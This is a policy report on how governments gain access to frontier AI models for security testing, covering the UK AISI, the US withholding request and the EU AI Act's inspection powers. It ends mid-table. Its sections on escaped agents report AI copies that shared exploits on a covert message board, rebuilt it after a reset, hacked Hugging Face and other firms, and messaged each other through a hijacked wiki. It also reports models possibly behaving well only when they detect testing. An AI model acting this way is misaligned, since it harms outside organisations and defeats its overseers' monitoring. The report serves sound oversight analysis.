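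AISI has also used frontier models for its own defence. Over two weeks, its staff had several models search a test copy of its research platform for incorrect security settings, and AISI found and fixed several real problems. The government's Cyber Coordination Centre has published a similar study. This benefit comes from using a strong model, so a ministry in Madrid could get it with an ordinary subscription if the safeguards allowed the work.

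The effect on ministers is the hardest to judge. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in April that AISI had already taken action based on its Mythos findings, according to The Decoder, but the published accounts do not say what it did. AISI's results are also not publicly known to have stopped any release. AISI has never presented itself as a regulator and does not certify models as safe, so a developer can still launch a model after a worrying result.

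### September 2026: Washington goes first

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model on 1 September without giving it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to add others. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the decision raised fears in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models.

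On 24 September POLITICO reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. The office wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. A senior official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release at the start of September, which is consistent with that policy if the American agencies had already finished reviewing it.

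The request put AISI in a queue, which can be as bad as a refusal when the release date is fixed. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Claude Opus 5.5 and two new OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, had gone on sale on 22 September. If American agencies use all the time before a launch, AISI gets the model when everybody else does. It can then buy the public version, but it needs the company's help to test a version without safeguards.

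The White House dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access. The gap was longer for Anthropic's strongest model, at least 40 days from the release of Mythos 5.1. The British government responded by preparing to argue for tougher AI security and international regulation, Butcher reports in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

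OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, so the change had a practical effect. But AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 in December, when Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 were already out, so it may still have lacked access to them.

Britain's cooperation with CAISI did not prevent any of this, because a different American office made the request. It did not help in June either, when the export order also cut off British users. The order's published wording contained no exception for AISI.

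### Whether a guest can be frank

AISI relies on companies for access to unreleased models, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism. If it embarrassed a company, it might get fewer days with the next model, or none, and the public might not hear about it. There is little direct evidence of such softening, partly because the terms of access are secret. A high score in a hacking test is also not clearly a criticism. AISI's report on Mythos Preview supported Anthropic's own public claim that the model was dangerously capable. Judging AISI's independence would require knowing what it does when a company says a model is safe and AISI's staff disagree.

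AISI and Anthropic have had one public disagreement of roughly this sort. After the August incident, both found that Mythos 5 had behaved the most aggressively of the models they tested and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum, they disagree on whether the newer models behaved better because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested. The second explanation is much worse for a developer, because a model that behaves well only under observation could be dangerous in use. AISI has also published a result that was probably unwelcome to Anthropic, that a free Chinese model performed about as well as Mythos 5.

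Limited testing time is a more concrete weakness. AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its release. In that time, AISI can run many attacks in parallel, but it cannot test one that would take the model a week. As models become able to complete longer tasks, a testing window of fixed length will cover less of what they can do.

AISI's defenders argue that companies share more with a partner than with an inspector. Even if a law entitled Britain to a model, they say, testers would still need the developer's engineers to help them remove safeguards and understand odd results, and engineers do this better willingly. The argument is plausible and fits AISI's record with OpenAI, but it assumes that the developer is free to cooperate. In September the pressure came from the White House. Neither goodwill at Anthropic nor a British law would have removed it, though a law would have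 given the company a legal duty to cite.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI should depend less on early access. It could help British testing companies meet a common standard, and it could research ways to verify what developers and AI agents do. Its testing software, Inspect, is free, and several other national institutes already use it. This work is useful, but ministers would not have learned from it in April what Mythos Preview could do.

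### What France and Germany have

| | AISI, United Kingdom | INESIA, France | BSI, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Directorate of the science ministry | Network of existing public bodies | Federal cybersecurity agency |
| Staff | More than 100 technical specialists | No separate workforce | More than 1,500, mostly on other work |
| Mandate | Test frontier models and advise government | Coordinate French research on AI evaluation and security | Protect federal networks, set standards and warn the public |
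| Access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Tested it | None reported | Talks with Anthropic, no testing |

France launched INESIA in early 2025 without giving it a legal status of its own. It brings together the cyber agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a government team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it jointly with the economy ministry's enterprise directorate. The members have much of AISI's expertise, but a developer looking for one team to test a model in a four-day window would have to deal with several employers. France's best opportunity for testing before release is Mistral, which let unnamed state authorities try Large 4 before it published the weights.

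Germany's BSI is much larger than AISI and, unlike AISI, has the legal power to examine IT products that are on the market or intended for it, and to demand technical information from their manufacturers. There is no public sign that it has used this power on a frontier model, and information alone would not let it run the model. Spain's AESIA mainly supervises how organisations use AI, so it is a poor template for testing hacking skills.

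France or Germany could afford to set up an institute like AISI alone. AISI's annual budget is equivalent to roughly €76 million, about a fifth of the price of the LUMI-AI supercomputer. They would need permission to pay specialists more than other officials, and a close working link with their cyber agency, as AISI has with the NCSC. They can already download Inspect, but they would need their own test networks, which can take months to build.

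AISI's access to models before release is harder to copy. AISI started early, when few governments were asking for it, and Britain has long-standing intelligence ties with the United States. Developers have little time before a launch and will not spend it on separate tests by 27 national institutes. In 2024 Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, complained that companies could not jump through hoops in every country. An EU member state would therefore do better to build a team that can contribute to a joint test than to negotiate for its own. The Commission is planning evaluation capacity at EU level, which could be used for joint tests.

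### Testing together

EU bodies have already tested AI with Britain, though not an unreleased frontier model. AISI and France's Inria agreed in February 2024 to cooperate on AI safety research. In July 2025 the European Commission and France joined AISI and institutes from countries including Japan, Singapore and Canada in a testing exercise. AISI led the part on hacking. The participants ran the same tests on AI agents to compare testing methods, not to rank the models. Small differences in method, such as the tools or the number of attempts, can change a score considerably.

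There is no public record that the Commission, France or Germany asked to join AISI's tests of Mythos Preview. Such a request would probably have needed Anthropic's consent, since AISI received the model under confidential terms. After September, it would be wise to ask Washington too. AISI also has reason to hesitate, because involving more testers creates more ways for an unfixed flaw or a way around a safeguard to leak.

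A more modest arrangement would avoid most of these problems. AISI could invite a few cleared specialists from the BSI, ANSSI or the AI Office to work in its team and on its machines, so that no model or result had to leave the building. Developers could approve the specialists in advance. Britain would gain extra staff and partners who share its interest in keeping access open. A developer or the White House could then not shut AISI out again without also shutting out several allies.

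European governments can test open-weight models without anyone's permission once the weights are public. AISI, INESIA and the BSI could divide the tests of the next Chinese open-weight model among themselves and publish one joint result within days. This would also give INESIA and the BSI the practice that AISI had before most developers trusted it with unreleased models.

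## The EU AI Act: the power to demand access

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order developers of the most powerful AI models to give it access for inspection, and to fine those that refuse, whereas Britain's AISI can only request access. But the Commission's power mostly begins when a developer puts a model on the EU market, and the AI Act exempts most research and testing before that. The first big test of this limit concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers and had not announced formal proceedings.

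### What developers must do

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, about as many as EUROPA could perform in its year of computing time. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example because it has many registered users.

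The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission decides. Article 53 requires technical documentation, and Article 54 requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

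Article 55 adds four duties. A developer must test its model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay; and protect the model and the machines that run it. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* mentions risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" has become important in the dispute over the escaped agents.

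Most of the relevant developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to meet these duties. Meta refused, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Signatories write a model report for each model, describing what it can do, how they tested it for systemic risks and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, or slightly later in some cases. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, says signatories must finish their risk assessment two weeks before the launch. The AI Office therefore receives the company's own account of its tests, usually too late to check it before the launch, but not the model itself.

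### What the Commission can demand

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | It needs them to check whether the developer complies |
| 92 | Test the model itself | Information was not enough, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce a risk must follow an evaluation that raised serious concern |
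| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer has had a chance to reply |

A developer that refuses access to its model also risks a fine. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how far an inspection can go. The European Commission may demand access to everything the developer's own employees can reach, including the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model. Its inspectors may examine and change the system's state while they use the model. They can also make the developer switch off any logging of their activity. This matters in a hacking test because a developer that saw the tasks could train its next model to pass them. Nothing AISI has published suggests that it has a right to such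 deep access.

In urgent cases, the same regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. A developer might challenge such an order in court, because Article 93 of the Act itself does not mention interim measures.

These powers could let the AI Office test Mythos without an invitation. The Commission's guidelines treat versions derived from the same large training run as one model, which would include Mythos and Fable, and Fable is on general sale in the EU. If the AI Office ordered employee-level access to Fable 5.2, it should therefore also learn what Mythos 5.2 can do. But the access would be for testing only, so ENISA or a bank could not use it to search its own software for flaws. The order would also not override American law. If the Commission had made such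 a demand during the June export order, Anthropic would have had to break either EU or American rules.

There is no public record of the European Commission using Article 92 on any model. The Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where those discussions fail. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model.

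### Where the Act stops

The duties fall on a "provider", which the Act defines as someone who develops a model and places it on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time, whether paid or free, for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, except "testing in real world conditions". The EU kept this exemption when it amended the Act in July 2026, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research or prototyping before their launch, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*.

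The Act's exemption for military, defence and national security uses covers AI systems but does not mention models, so a model that Mistral sells to both banks and armies remains subject to the Act. The Commission would have no right to inspect a hacking model that the French armed forces trained for their own use, because they would never place it on the market and the Act leaves national security to the member states.

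Lawyers can argue either way about whether the Act covers a limited preview. The definition of supply does not require a general release or payment, so giving a model to a single German bank could be enough. Project Glasswing also looked more like a service than a trial, since members searched their own real software and Anthropic set a price for use beyond the free allowance. CMS, however, thinks Anthropic could probably have relied on the exemption for research and testing. In April the Commission would have had a weak case under either reading, because all the named members were American. Its case became much stronger in June, when Anthropic invited organisations from seven EU countries.

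Internal use is harder to bring under the Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) sets out three conditions for treating a developer's use of a model in its own AI system as purely internal. The use must not be essential to a product or service for others, it must not affect people's rights, and the model must not have systemic risk. On this reading, use of the most powerful models never qualifies. But the explanation rests on a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but cannot create a duty. It also assumes that the developer has put the system into service, which for a company's own use means use in the EU. A model used only by employees in San Francisco is probably outside the Act. The Commission would have a better case if staff in the company's Dublin office used it every day.

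The Act almost certainly does not cover a model that its developer withholds from Europe. CMS asks whether the Act might still apply if someone used such a model to hack European systems, because one provision covers output used in the EU. But that provision refers to AI systems, not models, so it is a weak basis for demanding access to a model. The Commission could therefore have no right to inspect a model used to attack Europeans.

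The notification duty in Article 52 is the European Commission's best legal basis for acting before a launch. A developer must notify once it knows that a model will reach the threshold, which usually happens before or during training. The Commission tells developers to notify when they know they are developing such a model. Opponents can reply that only providers have to notify, and that a company becomes a model's provider only when it places the model on the market. The Commission has the better argument if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU, because the words "will be met" in Article 52 would otherwise have little purpose, but it has almost no argument if the developer has no such plan.

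The AI Office learns from a notification that a model exists and why it reaches the threshold, but the notification does not let anyone test the model. The AI Office can still start preparing tests and choosing experts then. The European Commission's *Article 92* also provides for a "structured dialogue" about a developer's internal tests and safeguards before the AI Office asks for access. A cooperative developer might offer early access during that dialogue.

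### One model from January to June

Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January, uses it internally in February, previews it to 50 partners in March and starts selling it in the EU in June. The model exceeds the threshold. The developer already sells older models in the EU, has signed the Code and has planned a European launch from the start.

| Month | What happens | What the Commission can demand | What it could claim with some legal risk |
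|---|---|---|---|
| January | Training ends | The notification, which was due earlier | Plans for testing and safeguards |
| February | Staff use the model | Nothing more | Compliance with Article 55, if the use takes place in the EU |
| March, no EU partners | The preview begins | Nothing more | Very little |
| March, with EU partners | The preview begins | Documents and answers about the preview | Access to the model and compliance with all the duties |
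| June | EU sales begin | Documents, the model report, access and corrective measures | – |

The developer should have notified the Commission before January. The Commission's guidelines expect developers to estimate, before the main training run begins, how much computing it will need, and the two-week notification period starts when they know the result. If the developer did not notify the Commission, the Commission could ask why and designate the model on its own initiative. It could also ask how the developer manages the risks of the older models it already sells, and the answers would give some indication of how it handles the new one.

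The model may be at its most dangerous in February, because the developer is still finding out what it can do and may not have finished its safeguards. The Commission also has the least power then. If the model escaped from a test and hacked a Dutch company, criminal law and data protection law would apply, but the developer could argue that the AI Act did not apply.

In March, the result depends on where the partners are based. If all 50 are American, the developer can claim that it has not yet launched the model in the EU. If one is a power company in Spain, the Commission can argue that the model is on the EU market and that every duty applies. A developer can avoid this argument by choosing no European partners, as Ieva Ilves suspected Anthropic of doing in April.

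In June the Commission can use all its powers, but if it consults the AI Board, sends a request and gives the developer two weeks to arrange access, testing is unlikely to start before July. That is six months after the end of training, and at the pace AISI has measured, the developer may by then be working on a much stronger successor. A fine would take even longer, because the developer gets at least 21 days to reply to the Commission's preliminary findings.

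### The agents that escaped

The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July, began with models looking for the answers to a test. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters recounts further details that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference on 5 August. Many copies of a model had turned an internal tool for distributing software into a message board, where they shared working exploits. OpenAI noticed only after about two months, because of an outage unrelated to its monitoring. It reset the board, but a model still running rebuilt it within two days. The copies went on sharing exploits and eventually got into Hugging Face.

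On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission before they told the public, according to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

Another case came to light in September. Outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* that OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when the report arrived. The Code gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable damage, so it is unclear whether either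 deadline applied.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

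OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews account relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

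On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Formal proceedings would allow the Commission to move towards a fine but would not mean it had found a breach.

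### Whether the Act covers the escapes

Küsters thinks the Hugging Face incident probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market. The Next Web notes that the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never released.

Digital SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, however, argues that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and that OpenAI sells that model in Europe, so the duties to secure it and report serious incidents do apply. This is probably the Commission's best argument, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU at the time. In that case, the internal test was not pre-release testing of that model.

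Stanciuc describes another theory, from people who know about the inquiry, that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Article 55 supports this theory because it mentions risks from "development". But under Article 2, the Act does not apply to development before a launch, and a court may hesitate to let one word in a list of duties override an exemption from the whole Act. The Commission might avoid this problem by pointing to models the companies already sold. If the companies tested those models in the same environments, the models' risk assessments should have covered weak containment.

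The exception for real-world testing is of limited use. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI intended to keep its models inside the laboratory, so the definition fits this case poorly, even though Hugging Face is part of the real world.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for earlier conduct. The Commission would have a safer case if it showed that a failure continued after 2 August. Giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request is a separate offence, so the Commission could fine a company for its answers even if the Act did not cover the escape.

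### Whether the AI Office can use its powers

The AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission announced a team of 38 more people at the end of July to monitor AI companies. Unlike AISI's technical specialists, the AI Office's staff also have to write legal decisions and supervise 30 companies. The AI Office has published no hacking test of its own on a frontier model.

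The AI Office can bring in outside experts. The Scientific Panel's 60 independent specialists include people who work on offensive hacking and on evaluating models. The panel can vote by simple majority to alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and the alert can lead to questions, a test or a formal designation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. However, most members have academic jobs and cannot leave them at short notice for a four-week test.

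The Commission may also hire specialised testing companies. When it judges whether a tester is independent, it must consider any contracts with the developer in at least the previous 12 months. The rule makes sense, but companies with experience testing frontier models have often gained it under contract with the developers, so the Commission will sometimes have to choose between an experienced tester and one without such ties.

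AI Office staff can probably check documents, compare a company's claims with its test results and notice evasive answers. Running a long hacking test on an unfiltered model is harder, as AISI's August incident showed. The office would do better to test models on the developer's machines than to ask for a copy of the weights, because a copy in Brussels would be a target for foreign intelligence services.

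CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) argues that the AI Office should be able to evaluate models' hacking skills itself, without relying on developers' word. Uuk reports that signatories to a November open letter to EU leaders similarly wanted the EU to be able to verify how much computing power a developer had used and whether its test results were right. Both capabilities are better investments than more people to read model reports, since a regulator that cannot repeat a test has little basis for disputing the result.

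Other sources of information require less effort. The AI Office now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers, and McNeil reports that the Commission may interview a company's staff during an investigation. An employee could have told the Commission about the message board weeks before OpenAI told the public.

### A confidential route for testing

Developers might offer their models earlier if they could do so without risking a leak or a fine. The Act already provides for something similar, the regulatory sandbox, in which a developer and a public authority agree on a plan and test an AI system before it goes on sale. If the developer follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the Act, though the developer still has to pay for any damage. Both sides must agree before the authority can publish its final report.

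The sandboxes are for AI systems, not for models alone, and national authorities run most of them. The July amendments allow the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox for certain systems, according to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act is already changing*. The office could use it for an AI agent built on the developer's own model, but legislators would have to extend the scheme to cover a model alone. The scheme would also have to work much faster, since national authorities have up to three months to answer an application, while AISI had four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra.

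A voluntary route would not reach developers that chose not to take part, and the US government could still ask American companies to wait. But a company that shows the AI Office a dangerous result today has reason to worry, because it is giving evidence to the body that can fine it. A voluntary route would address that worry, which a new duty would make worse.

### A duty before release

Legislators could instead require developers to give the AI Office access before an EU launch. A 30-day access period would match the maximum in the American voluntary arrangement. If both governments tested at the same time, the EU requirement would add no delay. If American agencies insisted on going first, as they did in September, the EU launch could come a month after the American one. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so European defenders would lose between a seventh and a quarter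 of their head start.

A shorter period would reduce this problem. AISI has shown that ten working days are enough to run a useful set of hacking tests. The period should start when the developer provides working access without the usual safeguards, since testing the model with them in place would reveal little about what a thief or a clever attacker could do with it. The AI Office would also need a deadline, after which the company could launch even if the tests were unfinished. Otherwise, a staff shortage in Brussels could delay the release of new models in Europe.

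The EU would have to amend the Act for this. It passed the July amendments less than eight months after the Commission proposed them, but they mostly simplified the rules, and companies would fight a new duty much harder. Signatories could agree to early access sooner through the Code, but that would not cover Meta or any other company that refused to sign.

### Reporting accidents before launch

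A narrower reform would deal with the agent incidents directly. Küsters proposes that the Commission use the Code, guidance or a separate procedure to clarify how developers should report serious incidents that occur in tests before a launch. He compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

Unauthorised access to any system outside the company should trigger the new rule, whatever the damage. The rule should not depend on the Act's present definition of a serious incident, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A model that broke into a server, copied a file and left might meet none of these conditions. A trigger based on unauthorised access would have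 covered Hugging Face, Anthropic's three companies and probably the wiki.

Extending all of Article 55 to internal use would go much further. In the worked example, the AI Office could then ask about the model from February onwards. But it would have to supervise work in California on models that might never reach a European customer, which most non-European governments would see as an intrusion. The EU has a better claim over accidents that damage European systems, and it can make reporting them a condition for companies that sell other models in the EU. Even a reporting requirement would fail if a developer didn't notice that its models had escaped, so the AI Office also needs reports from victims and outside researchers.

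### Whether companies would keep their models out of Europe

Companies can avoid any duty tied to the EU market by staying out of it, and some have done so for a while. In 2023, Google launched its chatbot Bard in the EU almost four months after the US, and Meta took more than five months to bring its social network Threads to the EU. In 2024, Meta barred EU companies from using some of its open-weight models. Most of the delayed products eventually arrived, which suggests that the companies considered the EU market worth the effort of complying.

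The threat is least convincing for models on general sale. A company that kept such a model out of the EU to avoid ten days of testing would lose a great deal of income, and its competitors would take the customers. Anthropic sold Fable 5 in the EU even though the Commission's enforcement powers were soon to take effect. The threat is more serious for a restricted model like Mythos, which has few European customers. For such a model, a duty could leave Europeans worse off, because they would lose the tool while attackers might still get it. If a filtered version of the model is also on sale, though, the Commission can already demand access through that version.

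A Chinese developer could exclude Europe in the licence for a downloadable model, but Europeans could still obtain the file. CEPS notes that when Italy banned the DeepSeek app in January 2025, people there could still download the weights. It therefore wants the EU to place duties on platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, which distribute most of these files. That might slow the spread of a dangerous model but would not stop it, because anyone with a copy can share it.

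American politics may deter the Commission more than a company's departure would. McNeil reports that recent EU fines on American technology companies have irritated President Trump, whose government could repeat the June order. The Commission could defend itself more easily if it applied the same short test to Mistral and Moonshot as to Anthropic. It should begin with the accident rule and the confidential route, which require little from companies that behave well. Pre-release access should become compulsory only once the AI Office has shown that it can finish a test on time.

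## The Commission's 2026 plan for access and information-sharing

The European Commission published its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence on 7 July 2026, less than four weeks before it could enforce the AI Act's rules on frontier models. The plan tries to improve access through published criteria, shared testing and perhaps joint purchasing. It adds no legal duties, and all of these measures depend on developers' cooperation. The plan also gives ENISA work on sharing information about flaws and attacks, and this information can partly replace access to a model. In December it emerged that American developers had found weaknesses in widely used encryption. The US government told Britain, but there is no public record that anyone told an EU authority in advance.

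### Criteria for access

The European Commission complains that developers often do not say how they choose the users of a restricted model. It is therefore preparing a "Blueprint for structured access" with ENISA as guidance for developers. The blueprint should set criteria for EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers, and explain how to identify suitable organisations. It should also set security conditions to stop attackers from reaching a restricted model through a badly protected account.

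The Commission also wants developers to tell Europeans early about planned access programmes, and it wants organisations with access to share what they learn. With such notice, ENISA could have asked for a place in Project Glasswing before it launched in April. National agencies that still had no access in September could have learned from ENISA's tests.

The Blueprint is due by the end of 2026. There was no public sign of it by early December.

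The Commission will have to decide what makes an organisation important enough to get access. Anthropic's measure in June was whether an attack could affect more than 100 million people. A purely national power grid or health service would struggle to qualify, because no EU country has that many inhabitants. The Commission could instead consider how badly an attack would harm one country and whether another organisation could take over the work. For example, Estonia's grid operator serves fewer than 1.5 million people, but they have no other grid to rely on.

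### Why developers might follow guidance

Developers do not have to follow the Blueprint, but they could benefit from doing so. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks, and the Code of Practice lists staged access as one example of how to do so. A company that uses the Commission's own criteria should find it easier to convince the AI Office that it released a model responsibly.

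The Blueprint could also save developers work. A company in San Francisco knows little about a regional water utility in Portugal, but the Portuguese cyber agency could vouch for it. And if the company turned down an applicant, it could point to public criteria.

These incentives are weaker for a company that already has all the customers it wants for its restricted model. The plan also does not specify who would be responsible if an approved user leaked a working exploit, and a developer that carries that risk alone will keep running its own checks. European criteria also cannot overcome an objection from the US government. In July, Anthropic still had to work with that government on bringing back its foreign partners, regardless of how well those partners protected their accounts.

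### When access ends

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the average time to repair flaws fell by about 47 per cent in 2025 as AI-driven scanning spread. It calls this a game-changer for defenders, but only if access stays reliable. Losing access to a model does more harm to an organisation that has built its repair process around it.

The Blueprint should therefore include contingency measures for the EU to take if a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws a model. The plan does not specify these measures. The Record connects them with the American controls of June.

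The June order suggests what the procedures need to cover. It arrived late on a Friday evening, Brussels time, so a useful procedure would have to work over a weekend, without a meeting of ministers. Officials would need a current list of the organisations affected, a replacement model already tested on the same tasks, and computers to run it. They would also have to know who gets computing time first, since a power company under attack needs it more urgently than a ministry doing a routine code review.

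The plan includes one of these ingredients, computing power. The Commission and the member states aim to open the AI Factories, the EU's publicly funded AI computing centres, for testing, training and running models for cyber defence. This is the only one of the plan's nine key actions without a date.

The Commission will also "explore" joint procurement, in which several governments buy access together. The EU bought Covid vaccines this way, which spared small countries from bidding against large ones. But price is rarely the obstacle to access to restricted AI. A search that uses 100 million tokens costs between $800 and $4,000 at the current price of Mythos 5.2, so $10 million would pay for at least 2,500 such searches. A joint contract would help more by securing terms such as advance notice of changes and equal treatment of all 27 countries.

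But a contract cannot guarantee supply on time. In 2021 AstraZeneca delivered far fewer vaccine doses than the EU expected. The Commission sued, and in September the company agreed to deliver the rest by the end of March 2022, many months late. A European court also cannot restore Anthropic's service if an American order forbids the company to serve foreigners.

### Risk and usefulness

The plan provides for an EU capacity to evaluate how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards work. It also provides for a secure testing platform where defenders can find out whether a model helps them do a particular job.

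The difference matters because a model can be dangerous without being useful to defenders. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 serious flaws in a hospital's software but also reports 10,000 that do not exist. An attacker with time to try them needs only one that works, but the hospital's two security specialists could not check them all. A less capable model that sorts warnings correctly would help the hospital more and worry regulators less.

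| | Evaluation capacity | Testing platform |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests | Systemic risks and safeguards | Defensive tasks such as scanning, repair and incident response |
| Who sets it up | Organisations chosen through a Commission call | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre |
| Who provides the model | The developer | Participants, through their own accounts |
| Who mainly uses the results | Developers and the AI Office | Public authorities and infrastructure operators |
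| Planned start | 2027 | End of 2026 |

Most of the leading organisations that test models for developers before release are outside the EU. The new capacity would give developers a European alternative. The European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says it will also support the AI Office. These two roles may conflict, because the Commission must consider an inspector's recent contracts with the developer. Testers who work for Anthropic in the spring may therefore be unsuitable to inspect it for the AI Office in the autumn. The Commission could avoid the problem by paying for the evaluations itself or by choosing at least two organisations.

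The platform will not provide models. Participants bring their own access and tools and pay their own costs, while ENISA controls entry and combines the results. A hospital without access to Mythos therefore cannot try it there, although it could test a downloaded model. The platform's main benefit is a safe place to test, where an operator could learn, for example, that an AI agent shuts down a pump when it tries to repair the pump's control software. The platform will use cyber ranges, mostly existing ones, and the Commission hopes that companies will contribute more.

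### What regulators can learn without the model

ENISA concluded in its July paper that repair was a bigger bottleneck than discovery. It could learn this without Mythos 5, by asking the people who do the repairs.

Developers' reports of the flaws they find are better evidence than test exercises in one respect, because they concern real software. But the number of flaws alone can mislead, since a company can find more by searching longer. A regulator should also ask how much the search cost. If one model finds a serious flaw for every $5,000 of use and its successor finds one for every $500, finding flaws has become ten times cheaper, and attackers will benefit too once they have a similar model. Developers could supply such figures without revealing any unfixed flaws.

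Threat intelligence shows what attackers do with a model. The developer often has the best view of this because it can see attackers' accounts and requests. After the June order, Anthropic promised to give the American government its reports on attackers before publishing them. In its plan, the Commission only asks ENISA to "explore ways" of improving such exchanges with AI companies. Asking Anthropic to promise Europe the same reports at the same time would be a modest request, since the company already writes them.

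Outside evaluators are a third source of information. The Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent evaluators test their models, with some exceptions, and to give the AI Office any resulting reports along with their own model report. These reports are more credible than a company's own account, but the company normally chooses the evaluator and decides how long it gets. If a model failed to break into a network during the test, the regulator cannot find out whether it would have succeeded with twice as much time.

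### One flaw on its way to a hospital

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are using. The manufacturer must warn its national response team and ENISA within 24 hours, send details within 72 hours and deliver a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. All reports go through a single platform run by ENISA.

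Suppose an American developer's unreleased model finds a flaw in a remote-access gateway made by a German company. Staff at a large Belgian hospital use the gateway to log in from home.

| What happens | Who learns of the flaw | Duty to inform a European authority |
|---|---|---|
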